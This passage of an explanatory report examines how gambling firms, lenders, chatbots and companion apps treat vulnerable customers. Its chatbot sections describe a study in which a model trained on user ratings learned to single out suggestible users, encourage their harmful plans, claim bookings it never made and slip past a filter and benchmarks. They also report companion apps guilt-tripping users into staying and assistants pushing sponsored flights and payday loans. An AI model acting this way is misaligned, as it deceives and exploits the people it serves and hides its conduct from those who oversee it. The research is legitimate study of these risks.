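That pattern may have another explanation. The study compared customers with their own earlier behaviour and had no uncontacted group. If a company picks people at a peak in their gambling, many will gamble less afterwards whatever it does. A customer who has just moved into the high-risk class is probably at such a peak, while one who has been there for years probably isn't. The older customers with high losses are also most like the participants in the original trial, where a call had a large effect, so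 it would be premature to give up on them.

Swedish data give an idea of how large this natural decline can be. Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, studied similar calls by Svenska Spel, which competes with private companies in sports betting and online casino games. They compared 1,420 high-risk customers who took the call with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. Over four weeks, average theoretical loss fell by about 25% in the first group and by 19% in the second, which received no advice. In the first group, 10% of customers set or lowered limits, against 5% in the second, and 11% blocked themselves from gambling, against 8%. Customers were not randomly assigned to the groups, so even these modest differences may partly reflect how people who answer the phone differ from those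 who don't.

Since October 2021, Dutch law has required licensed online gambling operators to monitor customers for signs of problem gambling and to contact those who show them. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, studied 2,576 customers of the national lottery operator's betting and casino site. The operator had contacted 1,876 of them by email and 700 by phone after a software program called Mentor helped identify them as at risk. Because the operator had not chosen at random whom to contact, the researchers looked for uncontacted customers to compare with them, matching on sex, similar age, and similar amounts staked and deposited in the previous 30 days.

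Over the next 30 days, 62% of the emailed customers and 66% of those telephoned reduced their deposits by more than their matches did. Auer and Griffiths would have expected 50% if contact had made no difference. Phone calls did not do significantly better than emails, and neither clearly reduced the number of days people gambled.

The study is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial. The researchers found no match for 38% of the contacted customers, mostly the heaviest spenders, because the operator had contacted nearly everyone at that level. The telephoned customers left out for this reason had deposited an average of €15,938 in a month. The 50% benchmark is also doubtful, because the researchers compared each customer with the combined figures of all that customer's matches, eight on average. If eight gamblers in ten halved their deposits without any contact and the other two tripled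 theirs, average deposits would stay the same, yet 80% of the gamblers would have done better than the average. Real deposits may be less lopsided than that, but a few large increases could still push the share who do better than average well above 50%, even if the contact had no effect.

Playtech, the owner of BetBuddy, has studied a firmer procedure. Staff at three gambling brands tried to telephone high-risk players over 12 days, sent messages to those they could not reach, and imposed a monthly loss limit on anyone they still could not contact. *Real world trial* (Sarkar, 2026), a conference abstract by a Playtech data scientist, covers 7,809 players. Their losses per gambling day were 45% lower in the five days after an intervention than in the five days before, and 36% lower when the comparison covered 15 days. The abstract mentions no control group, so we cannot tell how much of the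 fall would have happened anyway.

### Taking the marketing away

All these studies concern protective contact. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite, promotions, by removing them. They recruited people in Australia who regularly bet on sports or races and were willing to stop receiving emails, texts, calls and app notifications from betting companies. About half had at least a moderate risk of problem gambling. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to opt out with every operator they used and send proof, while the others kept receiving offers. All participants reported their betting every two days for two weeks in August 2023.

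| Over two weeks | Marketing continued (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Money staked (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

The list of harms had ten items, including feeling distressed about one's betting. If the marketing caused the differences, it raised stakes by almost two-thirds among people who already had accounts. That would weaken the argument that betting companies advertise only to win customers from one another.

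The Australian result has a serious weakness, however, because the researchers excluded 151 people who had been told to opt out but did not prove that they had, leaving fewer than 40% of that group. Those who remained had contacted every operator and saved the confirmations, so they may have been better organised or more determined to cut down than the other group, who did not have to do anything similar. The Norwegian researchers had a similar problem, but they also removed the matched controls and could check their result against everyone originally assigned. The Australian results also rely on self-reports, and Rockloff and colleagues, who had not registered their analysis in advance, describe it as exploratory. The direction of the effect is plausible, but 39% may well be too high.

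Another randomised study gave gamblers inducements such as bonuses. *Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* concluded that inducements may increase the money people stake and their sense of losing control, and could lead to extreme spending, especially among at-risk gamblers. It recommended using an algorithm to identify these gamblers so that operators could exclude them from promotions.

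### Whether protected customers stay longer

When a call persuades a customer to gamble less, the operator loses money. Before the Norwegian trial, the average participant's theoretical loss was about 5,540 kroner every four weeks. If the customers who took the six-minute call began near that average, the extra fall of 23 percentage points in their theoretical loss cost Norsk Tipping roughly 16,600 kroner (about €1,750) a year for each of them. Jonsson accepts that the company "undoubtedly" loses money by making the calls, at least in the short term.

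The trial gives some evidence that the calls neither drove customers away, as a commercial operator might have feared, nor made them stay longer, as the industry could argue. More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, and Jonsson told Science Norway (*Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*) that the groups did not differ in this respect. He had expected more people to quit.

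More than 93 in 100 customers stayed without a call, so calling could keep at most seven more. Each customer who took the call brought in about a quarter less than an uncontacted one, and would have to remain a customer about a third longer to make up the difference. The argument that longer stays make up for the lost revenue also assumes that heavy losers soon run out of money without intervention, yet the uncontacted group was still losing at 93% of its earlier rate over the following year. They may run out later, or customers may run out sooner at other companies. Norsk Tipping makes every customer set a loss limit, which could be no higher than 20,000 kroner a month when Science Norway reported on the trial, and this probably slows the harm.

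Retention at Norsk Tipping is also a poor guide to retention in a competitive market. A Norwegian who resents the call has few other legal places to gamble, but a customer of a private bookmaker can open an account with a rival in minutes. If he does, the bookmaker loses revenue and the customer may be no better off.

The trial therefore gives good evidence that contacting gamblers protects them and reduces the operator's revenue, but it does not show whether a private company would choose to accept that loss. The state owns Norsk Tipping and also pays part of the cost of treatment and ruined finances, so savings there partly offset the fall in gambling revenue. Private shareholders would not receive those savings. In the Netherlands, the law required the contact. In the doctoral thesis that contained the trial, Jonsson concluded that a duty of care must be mandatory to be effective.

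Norsk Tipping chose its participants by their losses alone, so another Norwegian trial should show more clearly what happens when a company acts on a risk score. Norsk Rikstoto, which runs horse betting, uses an algorithm to flag high-risk customers every day. According to FindATrial's *Proactive phone calls to Norsk Rikstoto customers to reduce risky gambling*, University of Bergen researchers are randomly assigning about 195 customers, each flagged on at least five of the previous 30 days, to a phone call or a control group. The trial began in February 2026 and is due to finish at the end of December. But Norsk Rikstoto, like Norsk Tipping, has a monopoly, according to Tundra Space's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*.

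## Experiments with chatbots rewarded for approval or engagement

In the Norwegian trial, researchers chose which gamblers to contact and trained callers decided what to say. A company that trains a chatbot on user approval may leave both choices to a training process that favours whatever replies users rate highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a chatbot would learn to identify the users it could manipulate.

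### Training on thumbs-up ratings

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024 that already had safety training. No real users took part. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot held conversations with simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
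3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They retrained the chatbot to make replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely, and began again with the new version.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. A company has good commercial reasons to try something similar, because its users provide ratings for free and people use a chatbot more if they like it.

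The experiment had four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or overspending, and gave high ratings if the chatbot encouraged it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a ticket or a table and received an error message the user could not see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

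When all users rewarded bad conduct, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, it learned to say it had made reservations when it had failed to, and its average rating rose from 2.9 to 8.3.

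### When only 2% of users can be manipulated

Many people who confide in a chatbot would rather hear an uncomfortable truth than have it endorse a relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful plans, while the others preferred appropriate help. The chatbot could read notes on each user, similar to a commercial assistant's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as, for example, dependent on the therapist's advice, and the others as independent, but did not include how either group would rate a reply.

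Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving well with the other 98%. One example used an independent and a suggestible version of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both sent the same message asking for help. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of the independent man's anger but told the suggestible one to shout more often.

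The average ratings show what the training rewarded.

| Version of the chatbot | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A company that watched only its average rating would be pleased with the third version. When 2% of users are gameable, the average rises from about 6.74 to 7.13, and almost 90% of the gain comes from people the chatbot treats well.

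The ratings also imply a threshold that nobody chose. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable. If normal replies earn the ratings in the first row and harmful replies those in the second, harmful replies earn more when

8.61p + 1.42(1 − p) > 4.30p + 6.79(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 0.55. This is a rough calculation, but it explains the targeting. A chatbot that knew only that 2% of its users were gameable would get the best ratings by treating everyone well. It gains from harmful replies only if it can tell who will welcome them. A surgeon's threshold weighs the harm of a needless operation, but here the harm to the user does not enter the calculation at all.

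To test whether the chatbot needed notes that almost told it whom to target, Williams and colleagues ran further experiments in which half the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that people who liked red would reward harmful advice, faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility. The two hardest versions had no notes. In one of these, users' first messages differed only subtly. In the other, they did not differ at all, so the chatbot had to learn from how each user replied. With these weaker cues, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users, who never rewarded harm.

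In all these versions, the chatbot was acting on an unlabelled signal, under an action rule that nobody had written.

The researchers also had a version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. About a man tempted to take methamphetamine to stay awake at work, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, its reasoning described the harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent, but it can contain clues about which users the model treats differently. When Carroll described these results in a talk on the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a listener asked whether a company could train a model to identify gameable users and keep their feedback out of the training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since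 the chatbot sometimes named the traits that made a user vulnerable. A company that did this would label the previously unlabelled signal of vulnerability and use it to protect users.

### Why the safeguards and the standard tests failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added to the training data examples from two public datasets that developers use to teach models to be harmless. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

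For the second remedy, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version solved the problem.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it recognised the harmful conversations and removed many of them. The chatbot still became harmful, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that the filter considered acceptable. A likely reason is that the more indulgent borderline replies still earned better ratings, so the chatbot learned to be more indulgent than the replies it trained on.

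In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot still avoided admitting errors in another way. When a user wanted a film festival pass and the booking system failed, the chatbot suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring and that a shorter film would be a better start. The filter often missed such nudges, even though the researchers had told it that the user could not see error messages and that hiding them was deceptive. A customer will eventually discover a false booking, but may never learn that the chatbot talked her out of one because the system had failed. In his talk, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each form of manipulation is removed.

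Standard tests also did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Lower scores are better.

| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy setting, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
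| Therapy setting, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy setting, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, because the test questions contained no sign of a gameable user and so didn't trigger the harmful behaviour. The safety data greatly improved the scores but left most of the harm in place, so a company relying on these tests could conclude that it had fixed the problem.

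Such behaviour can spread to other settings. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about reservations when the researchers moved it to the booking setting, and its rating there rose from 2.9 to 7.7. But the version that targeted 2% of users behaved much as before in the other settings. Finding harm this narrow requires examining replies to the kinds of users who were in the training data, and usually only the company that trained the model can do that.

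### How far the result carries over to real chatbots

The simulation was artificial in several ways. The booking system always failed, and risky decisions in the advice setting always turned out well at first. The gameable users were also unusually consistent in rewarding bad advice, which made the pattern easier to learn.

Williams and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show how often this happens in practice. Repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They argue that only a small minority of real users would have to reward harmful answers for the result to hold, which is plausible because people like validation and often rate a reply before its consequences arrive. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Those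 raters did not face the same kind of harm, so the study is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for the targeting of vulnerable people.

The models' small size is a less convincing objection. The researchers repeated the four main experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, and harmful behaviour rose in these too. The largest has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, though all of the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model would be better at recognising suggestible users, even if it might also be better at recognising harmful requests.

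Some evidence comes from real products. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, though a few well-known cases cannot establish that this training caused the behavior. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model that had become overly agreeable, which at least shows that a large developer can release such a model by mistake. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to others.

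Much of the newer research gives a model its goal through instructions rather than training, so it tests whether assistants exploit vulnerable people when a company gives them a reason to. The results vary with the task and the model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most in one task did not reliably manipulate most in another. The highest rates of manipulation also occurred only under instructions that openly permitted it, which are unusual in real products.

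### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. The study first measured how often users say goodbye, which they did in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other datasets. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to tell the app they are leaving.

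The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 of each app's replies to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
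| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed they would be hurt if the user left, hinted at something worth staying for, or described holding the user back by force.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. They randomly assigned each participant to receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

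| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The time people spent rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after some other replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the companion. If a company trained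 its chatbot to increase the number of messages, the chatbot would be rewarded even for messages in which people said they were leaving.

In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the largest effect. Concern for reputation may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest tactics. But hinting at something unsaid kept people talking longest, and only 4% of those who continued reacted negatively.

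We can't tell from the audit why the apps behaved as they did. Manipulative replies came after only four exchanges with an invented user, so the apps were not singling out lonely or distressed people. The replies may come from training for engagement, from instructions that define a character, or from the model's imitation of dramatic fiction. Flourish, a wellbeing-focused public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), sold no paid extras when the researchers tested its app, and the app gave no manipulative replies. That fits the idea that incentives matter, but it is a single app. Chai fits the idea less well, because its developer has published research on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that sold extras.

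### Whether assistants steer users towards a sponsor

An assistant can also serve a business that pays for recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 regular readers of ebooks, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". Among people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Among those who used an assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people, 61% chose a sponsored book.

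A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced that figure only to 56%, and this difference too could be due to chance. Telling the assistant to hide its purpose lowered the figure to 41%, but only 15% of people in that group noticed any bias. The five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects. The stakes were low, however, since sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and participants were about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whether or not the assistant had persuaded them. The study shows that assistants can redirect choices, but it did not compare vulnerable people with others.

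*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's circumstances, though with simulated users. It used 12 models, mostly ones that anyone can download, to repeat an earlier study by Addison Wu and others. Each model acted as a travel site's assistant and had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much, after an instruction that mildly favoured the sponsors. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%.

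The assistants steered poorer users less. In the original study, they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones, and all ten downloadable models showed the same pattern. Maier and colleagues also varied both the user's wealth and the site's commission in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rates by no more than 7 percentage points. The model seems to have followed the sponsor's wishes mainly when the user could afford the flight, and it was evidently not maximising the site's revenue.

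That restraint disappeared in another test, where the user described financial distress and the instructions told the assistant to promote three payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. Two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned the user against borrowing. They put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too small a sample to be sure. The OpenAI models were also old, and one of them, GPT-4o, rarely followed a similar instruction to advertise study aids to someone with an easy maths problem. Even so, most of these models evidently had no firm rule against offering costly credit to a person in financial trouble.

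Maier and colleagues found that users could protect themselves in the flight test with a short request that first asked for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI ones. But the request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which may explain much of the effect. The researchers did not try the request with the payday lenders, and doubted that people in financial distress could compare offers.

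In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, assistants used a passenger's lack of money as a reason to take a poor offer. Across nine downloadable models, a simple instruction to promote one option raised the share of replies that did so from 14% to 54%. When customers mentioned money trouble, the models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to use their situation as leverage than when customers said the opposite. Mentioning distress raised the likelihood by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted that they did not understand the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who claimed to know it well, although economic models suggest that a profit-maximising seller would exploit them most. The assistants appear to have used whatever personal detail made a convincing argument, and a lack of money works better for that than a lack of knowledge.

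One newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies, even when it was told this was company policy or offered points for success. A model's developer can therefore overrule the business that deploys it, at least in tests of this kind. Advertising in live products is also more limited than in these experiments. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), chat assistants that carry advertising generally show it in separate, labelled units, and no publicly documented system auctions places inside the answers.

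An outsider would struggle to check whether that remains true. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the classifiers were right 79% of the time. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. It was harder still to tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model's own tendencies. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, classifiers trained only on open instructions did barely better than guessing. Training on several styles of instruction helped considerably, but the instructions themselves are the surest evidence of what a company told its assistant to do, and customers never see them.

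## What customer records show in lending and gambling

Outsiders have seen some of the records that lenders and betting companies keep on their customers. Regulators can demand them, researchers can collect the letters that customers receive, and in Europe anyone can ask a company for a copy of their data. Unlike most experiments with chatbots, these records concern real loans, offers and losses. Even so, they may not show why a lender made a loan to a struggling borrower. The reason could be greed, a sensible view of the risk or an out-of-date credit file.

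### Loans that pay the lender and hurt the borrower

In *Preventing financial distress by predicting unaffordable consumer credit agreements*, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2017) studied records of 7.2 million payday loans and 7.7 million unsuccessful applications in Britain from January 2014 to June 2015. Their employer, the FCA, had the legal power to collect this data. They matched the 2.4 million applicants to their credit files, which list debts and late payments.

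They call a loan unaffordable if the information available at the time indicates a high risk that it will leave the borrower in financial distress. Distress can mean missing other payments, going without essentials or borrowing again to repay. An unforeseeable job loss later does not by itself make a loan unaffordable. Sorting applicants by whether their loans would be affordable and whether they would be profitable gives four groups.

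| | Low risk of distress | High risk of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Lender expects a loss | Refused | Refused |
| Lender expects a profit | Accepted | Accepted, unless a rule forbids it |

The profitable but unaffordable group exists because the lender's risk differs from the borrower's. If d is the probability that the borrower fails to repay, L the sum lent and F the fee, a lender with no other costs expects a profit when

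(1 − d)F > dL,

which means when d is below F/(F + L). On a £200 loan with a £50 fee, the lender can accept anyone with less than a 20% chance of default. If the fee is £100, the limit rises to 33%. The borrower's distress matters to this calculation only if it makes her default on this particular loan. If she repays it by missing the rent and her credit card bill, she is a good customer, and a better one if she then has to borrow again.

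The borrower must also want the loan. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt mention overconfidence and giving the present too much weight as possible reasons, but add that some people may judge, perhaps correctly, that they would be in greater distress without the loan. They expect the conflict of interest to be worse where sales staff earn large commissions and where much of the revenue comes from add-ons, arrears or refinancing. A credit card customer who always makes the minimum payment but never clears the debt can be both a low credit risk and a steady source of interest.

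Guttman-Kenney and Hunt examined how far the two risks diverge by comparing two numbers that a lender could know before deciding. They used a credit score for the likelihood of repaying a payday loan and the debt-to-income ratio, which divides a person's non-mortgage debts by yearly income after tax. The correlation was only −0.1, so a lender who ranks applicants by credit score learns almost nothing about how large their debts are relative to their income.

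Credit scores and debt relative to income both predicted missed payments. The researchers sorted 1.3 million borrowers into 400 groups, using 20 bands for each measure, and checked who had missed a payment on any debt six months after the loan. The share who had ranged from 17% to 99% across the groups. Debt made the most difference once a borrower owed about a year's income or more. With the credit score held constant, these borrowers' odds of a missed payment were about eight times those of borrowers in the lowest debt band. An eightfold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 89%.

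Borrowers in some of the more indebted bands were more likely to repay the payday loan itself than some borrowers with smaller debts, although they were also more likely to fall behind on their debts as a whole. They look very much like the customers the theory describes, who are profitable for the lender but can't afford the loan.

A lender could often foresee the distress because it had already begun. Fifty-three percent of borrowers had a missed payment on file in the month they applied. When the researchers kept only people with no such problem in the month before the loan, their model's pseudo R-squared fell from 0.40 to 0.06, where zero means no predictive power. A very high debt-to-income ratio still indicated extra risk, but most new distress was hard to predict.

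It is also unclear whether the loans caused the distress. A year after taking out a loan, 67% of borrowers had a missed payment, but their finances had been getting worse before they applied. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt hoped to test for an effect by comparing people a lender accepted with similar people it refused soon afterwards because its checks had changed. They gave up because acceptance rates fluctuated from day to day and they could not be sure why lenders had refused people.

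Instead they compared successful with unsuccessful applicants, adjusting for what the credit files contained. Those who got a loan within 30 days had slightly lower odds of missing payments on other debts six months later (odds ratio 0.87). But lenders choose whom to accept, so the successful applicants may have been in better financial shape to begin with. Lenders did lend to people whose difficulties they could foresee, but it is unclear whether refusing those people would have helped them.

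Some of the lenders' mistakes were also excusable because credit files could be inaccurate. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt compared the files that two credit reference agencies held on 1.2 million borrowers and found a 24% difference in the total debt recorded. For the typical borrower, the difference was about £1,200. Files could also be a month or two out of date. A careful lender might therefore approve a loan it would have refused using the other agency's data.

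But lenders have less reason to improve their affordability checks than their credit scores. A lender soon learns whether its credit scores work, because inaccurate ones cost it money, but it has no comparable way to learn whether its affordability checks prevent distress. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt suggest that a lender might reasonably consider a check effective if it turns away few applicants and leads to no complaints. They add that some firms may adopt checks that let them claim to have considered affordability but hardly change whom they lend to.

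### Following borrowers over time

The FCA has since tried out such predictions for its own use. In *Technical Annex*, Barra, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2026) followed the credit files of more than 400,000 people from 2017 to 2024 and put each person in one of five categories for every six-month window. Bankruptcy, a default or three months of arrears counted as "distress", while a recent missed payment or several new accounts in quick succession put a person "at risk". The other three categories were mortgage holders, people with at least two other credit accounts, and people who made little use of credit.

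Of the people at risk in one period, 17% were in distress in the next, 39% were still at risk, and 32% had become mortgage holders or active borrowers with no warning signs. If a lender froze the credit of everyone at risk, it would restrict nearly six people for each one who was about to fall into distress. Offering help instead would do the other five little harm.

Barra and colleagues also built models to predict how soon a person would first fall into distress. They tested each model on pairs of people, checking how often it gave the higher risk score to the person who got into distress sooner. The better model was right for 95% of pairs, and a simpler one that is easier to explain was right for 86%. Missed payments were among the strongest predictors, and distress is itself largely a matter of missed payments, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Barra and colleagues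 acknowledge that credit files can also give a false picture of hardship. For example, a homeowner who skips meals to keep up the mortgage would look secure.

In *Spotting risk earlier by tracking consumer credit journeys*, Walters, the FCA's director of consumer finance, says the FCA wants to use this work to supervise firms earlier and with better targeting. Walters points out that the FCA sees more of the market than any single firm does. It also has no loans to sell, so it loses no revenue by using the prediction to protect people. A lender with the same model could use it to find people who will soon be desperate for money.

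### Who received the worse credit card offers

American credit card companies used to find most of their customers by post, and their letters show what they offered to whom. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, analysed more than 1.3 million of these offers. A market research firm had paid a panel of over 4,000 households a month to hand over every card offer they received, and had recorded the households' income, education, age and family circumstances. The main results cover 849,672 offers from 1999 to 2007, before the financial crisis and the American law on card fees that followed it.

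Ru and Schoar distinguish front-loaded charges, such as an annual fee, from "back-loaded" ones that a customer may not expect to pay, such as late fees, fees for exceeding the credit limit and the penalty interest rate that applies after missed payments. To measure how far a company hid a charge, they converted scans of the letters into text, recorded the page and print size of each charge and reward, and calculated how difficult each page was to read. Complete scans existed for about three-quarters of the offers.

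Every card offer with cash back or air miles mentioned them on the envelope or the first page. Only 6% of offers gave the late fee there, and those fees were lower than average. Ru and Schoar argue that this helps to separate two explanations for cards that are cheap at first and expensive later. Someone short of cash may sensibly choose such a card, and a company that wanted her as a customer would display the terms clearly. A company that expects people to overlook the terms has a reason to hide them.

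But all sellers play down their products' worst features, so it matters more whether card companies sent different letters to different customers. The table compares offers to people with a graduate degree with offers to people who had not finished high school, holding income, age, household type, state and card company constant.

| Term | Average offer | Difference for the most educated |
|---|---|---|
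| Late fee | $33.19 | $0.65 lower |
| Over-limit fee | $30.16 | $1.18 lower |
| Annual fee | $11.03 | about $1.29 higher |
| Low introductory interest rate | 44% of offers | 4.8 percentage points less common |

These differences are small. About 92% of offers had a late fee between $29 and $39, which left little room for larger differences. The presentation differed more. Offers to the most educated people were 2.6 percentage points more likely to show the late fee on the front page, a large gap given that only 6% of all offers showed it there. The back pages, which contained most of the detailed terms, were harder to read in letters to less educated people, which suggests that the purpose was not to inform them.

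People who had not finished high school also received more offers that were worse than another offer in all 14 respects that the researchers could compare. Ru and Schoar conclude that banks expected these customers not to compare offers carefully. But the researchers compared offers sent to groups of similar households over a year, so the same family may not have received both offers.

Risk-based pricing, the obvious innocent explanation, fits the data poorly, even though less educated people might be more likely to default. Lenders normally charge for risk through the ordinary interest rate, which barely varied with education once income was held constant. Late fees actually rose with income. The results also held when Ru and Schoar repeated the analysis on data that included credit scores.

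Their second test used changes in unemployment insurance. A card company that attracts people who do not understand the cost of borrowing may end up with customers who cannot pay. Unemployment benefits reduce this risk by giving customers who lose their jobs some income. If fear of default had been restraining the companies, they should have relied more on hidden charges once benefits rose. American states raised benefits at different times, so Ru and Schoar could compare offers in states that raised them by at least 10%, in the year before and the year after the increase, with offers in other states.

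After such an increase, the share of offers with a low introductory rate rose by 12.3 percentage points (18.9%), and late fees rose by 91 cents (2.7%). Annual fees and ordinary interest rates did not clearly change. Companies became less likely to put late fees and penalty rates on the front page of their letters, and they wrote that page in simpler language. The move towards back-loaded charges was stronger in offers to people without a college education, and the back pages of the letters these people received became harder to read.

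Late fees rose when borrowers became safer, whereas they should have fallen if they merely covered the cost of bad debts. This fits the economic argument that a lender protects naive customers only as far as it expects to lose money from their defaults. Companies may instead have competed harder for the safer customers by offering low introductory rates, and recovered the money through late fees. Economic models predict this even if companies have no plan to exploit the less educated, although the money would still come from people who did not expect to pay it. States may also have raised benefits when other changes in their economies were affecting late fees.

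Ru and Schoar observed what companies offered, but not which offers people accepted or what they paid. Education is also only a rough guide to who will misjudge a card. Even so, the study is good evidence that card companies adjusted both the charges and their presentation to the kind of person receiving the offer.

### What a bank account reveals

Card companies of that period could buy mailing lists with details such as a household's income and education. Lenders can now ask applicants to share their bank transactions through a system called open banking, which lets customers give other companies access to them. In *The Double-edged Sword Of Big Data And Information Technology For The Disadvantaged*, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) analysed 180 million transactions by about 100,000 people who had applied to a British lender. The lender makes small loans, mostly to public sector workers,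 and checks applicants' bank accounts instead of using a credit score.

Kim and colleagues used FCA guidance to define six yes-or-no indicators of financial vulnerability. The guidance covers problems such as insufficient funds, too much debt, erratic income and being unable to absorb a rise in rent. They trained three types of machine learning model to predict the indicators from people's financial behaviour.

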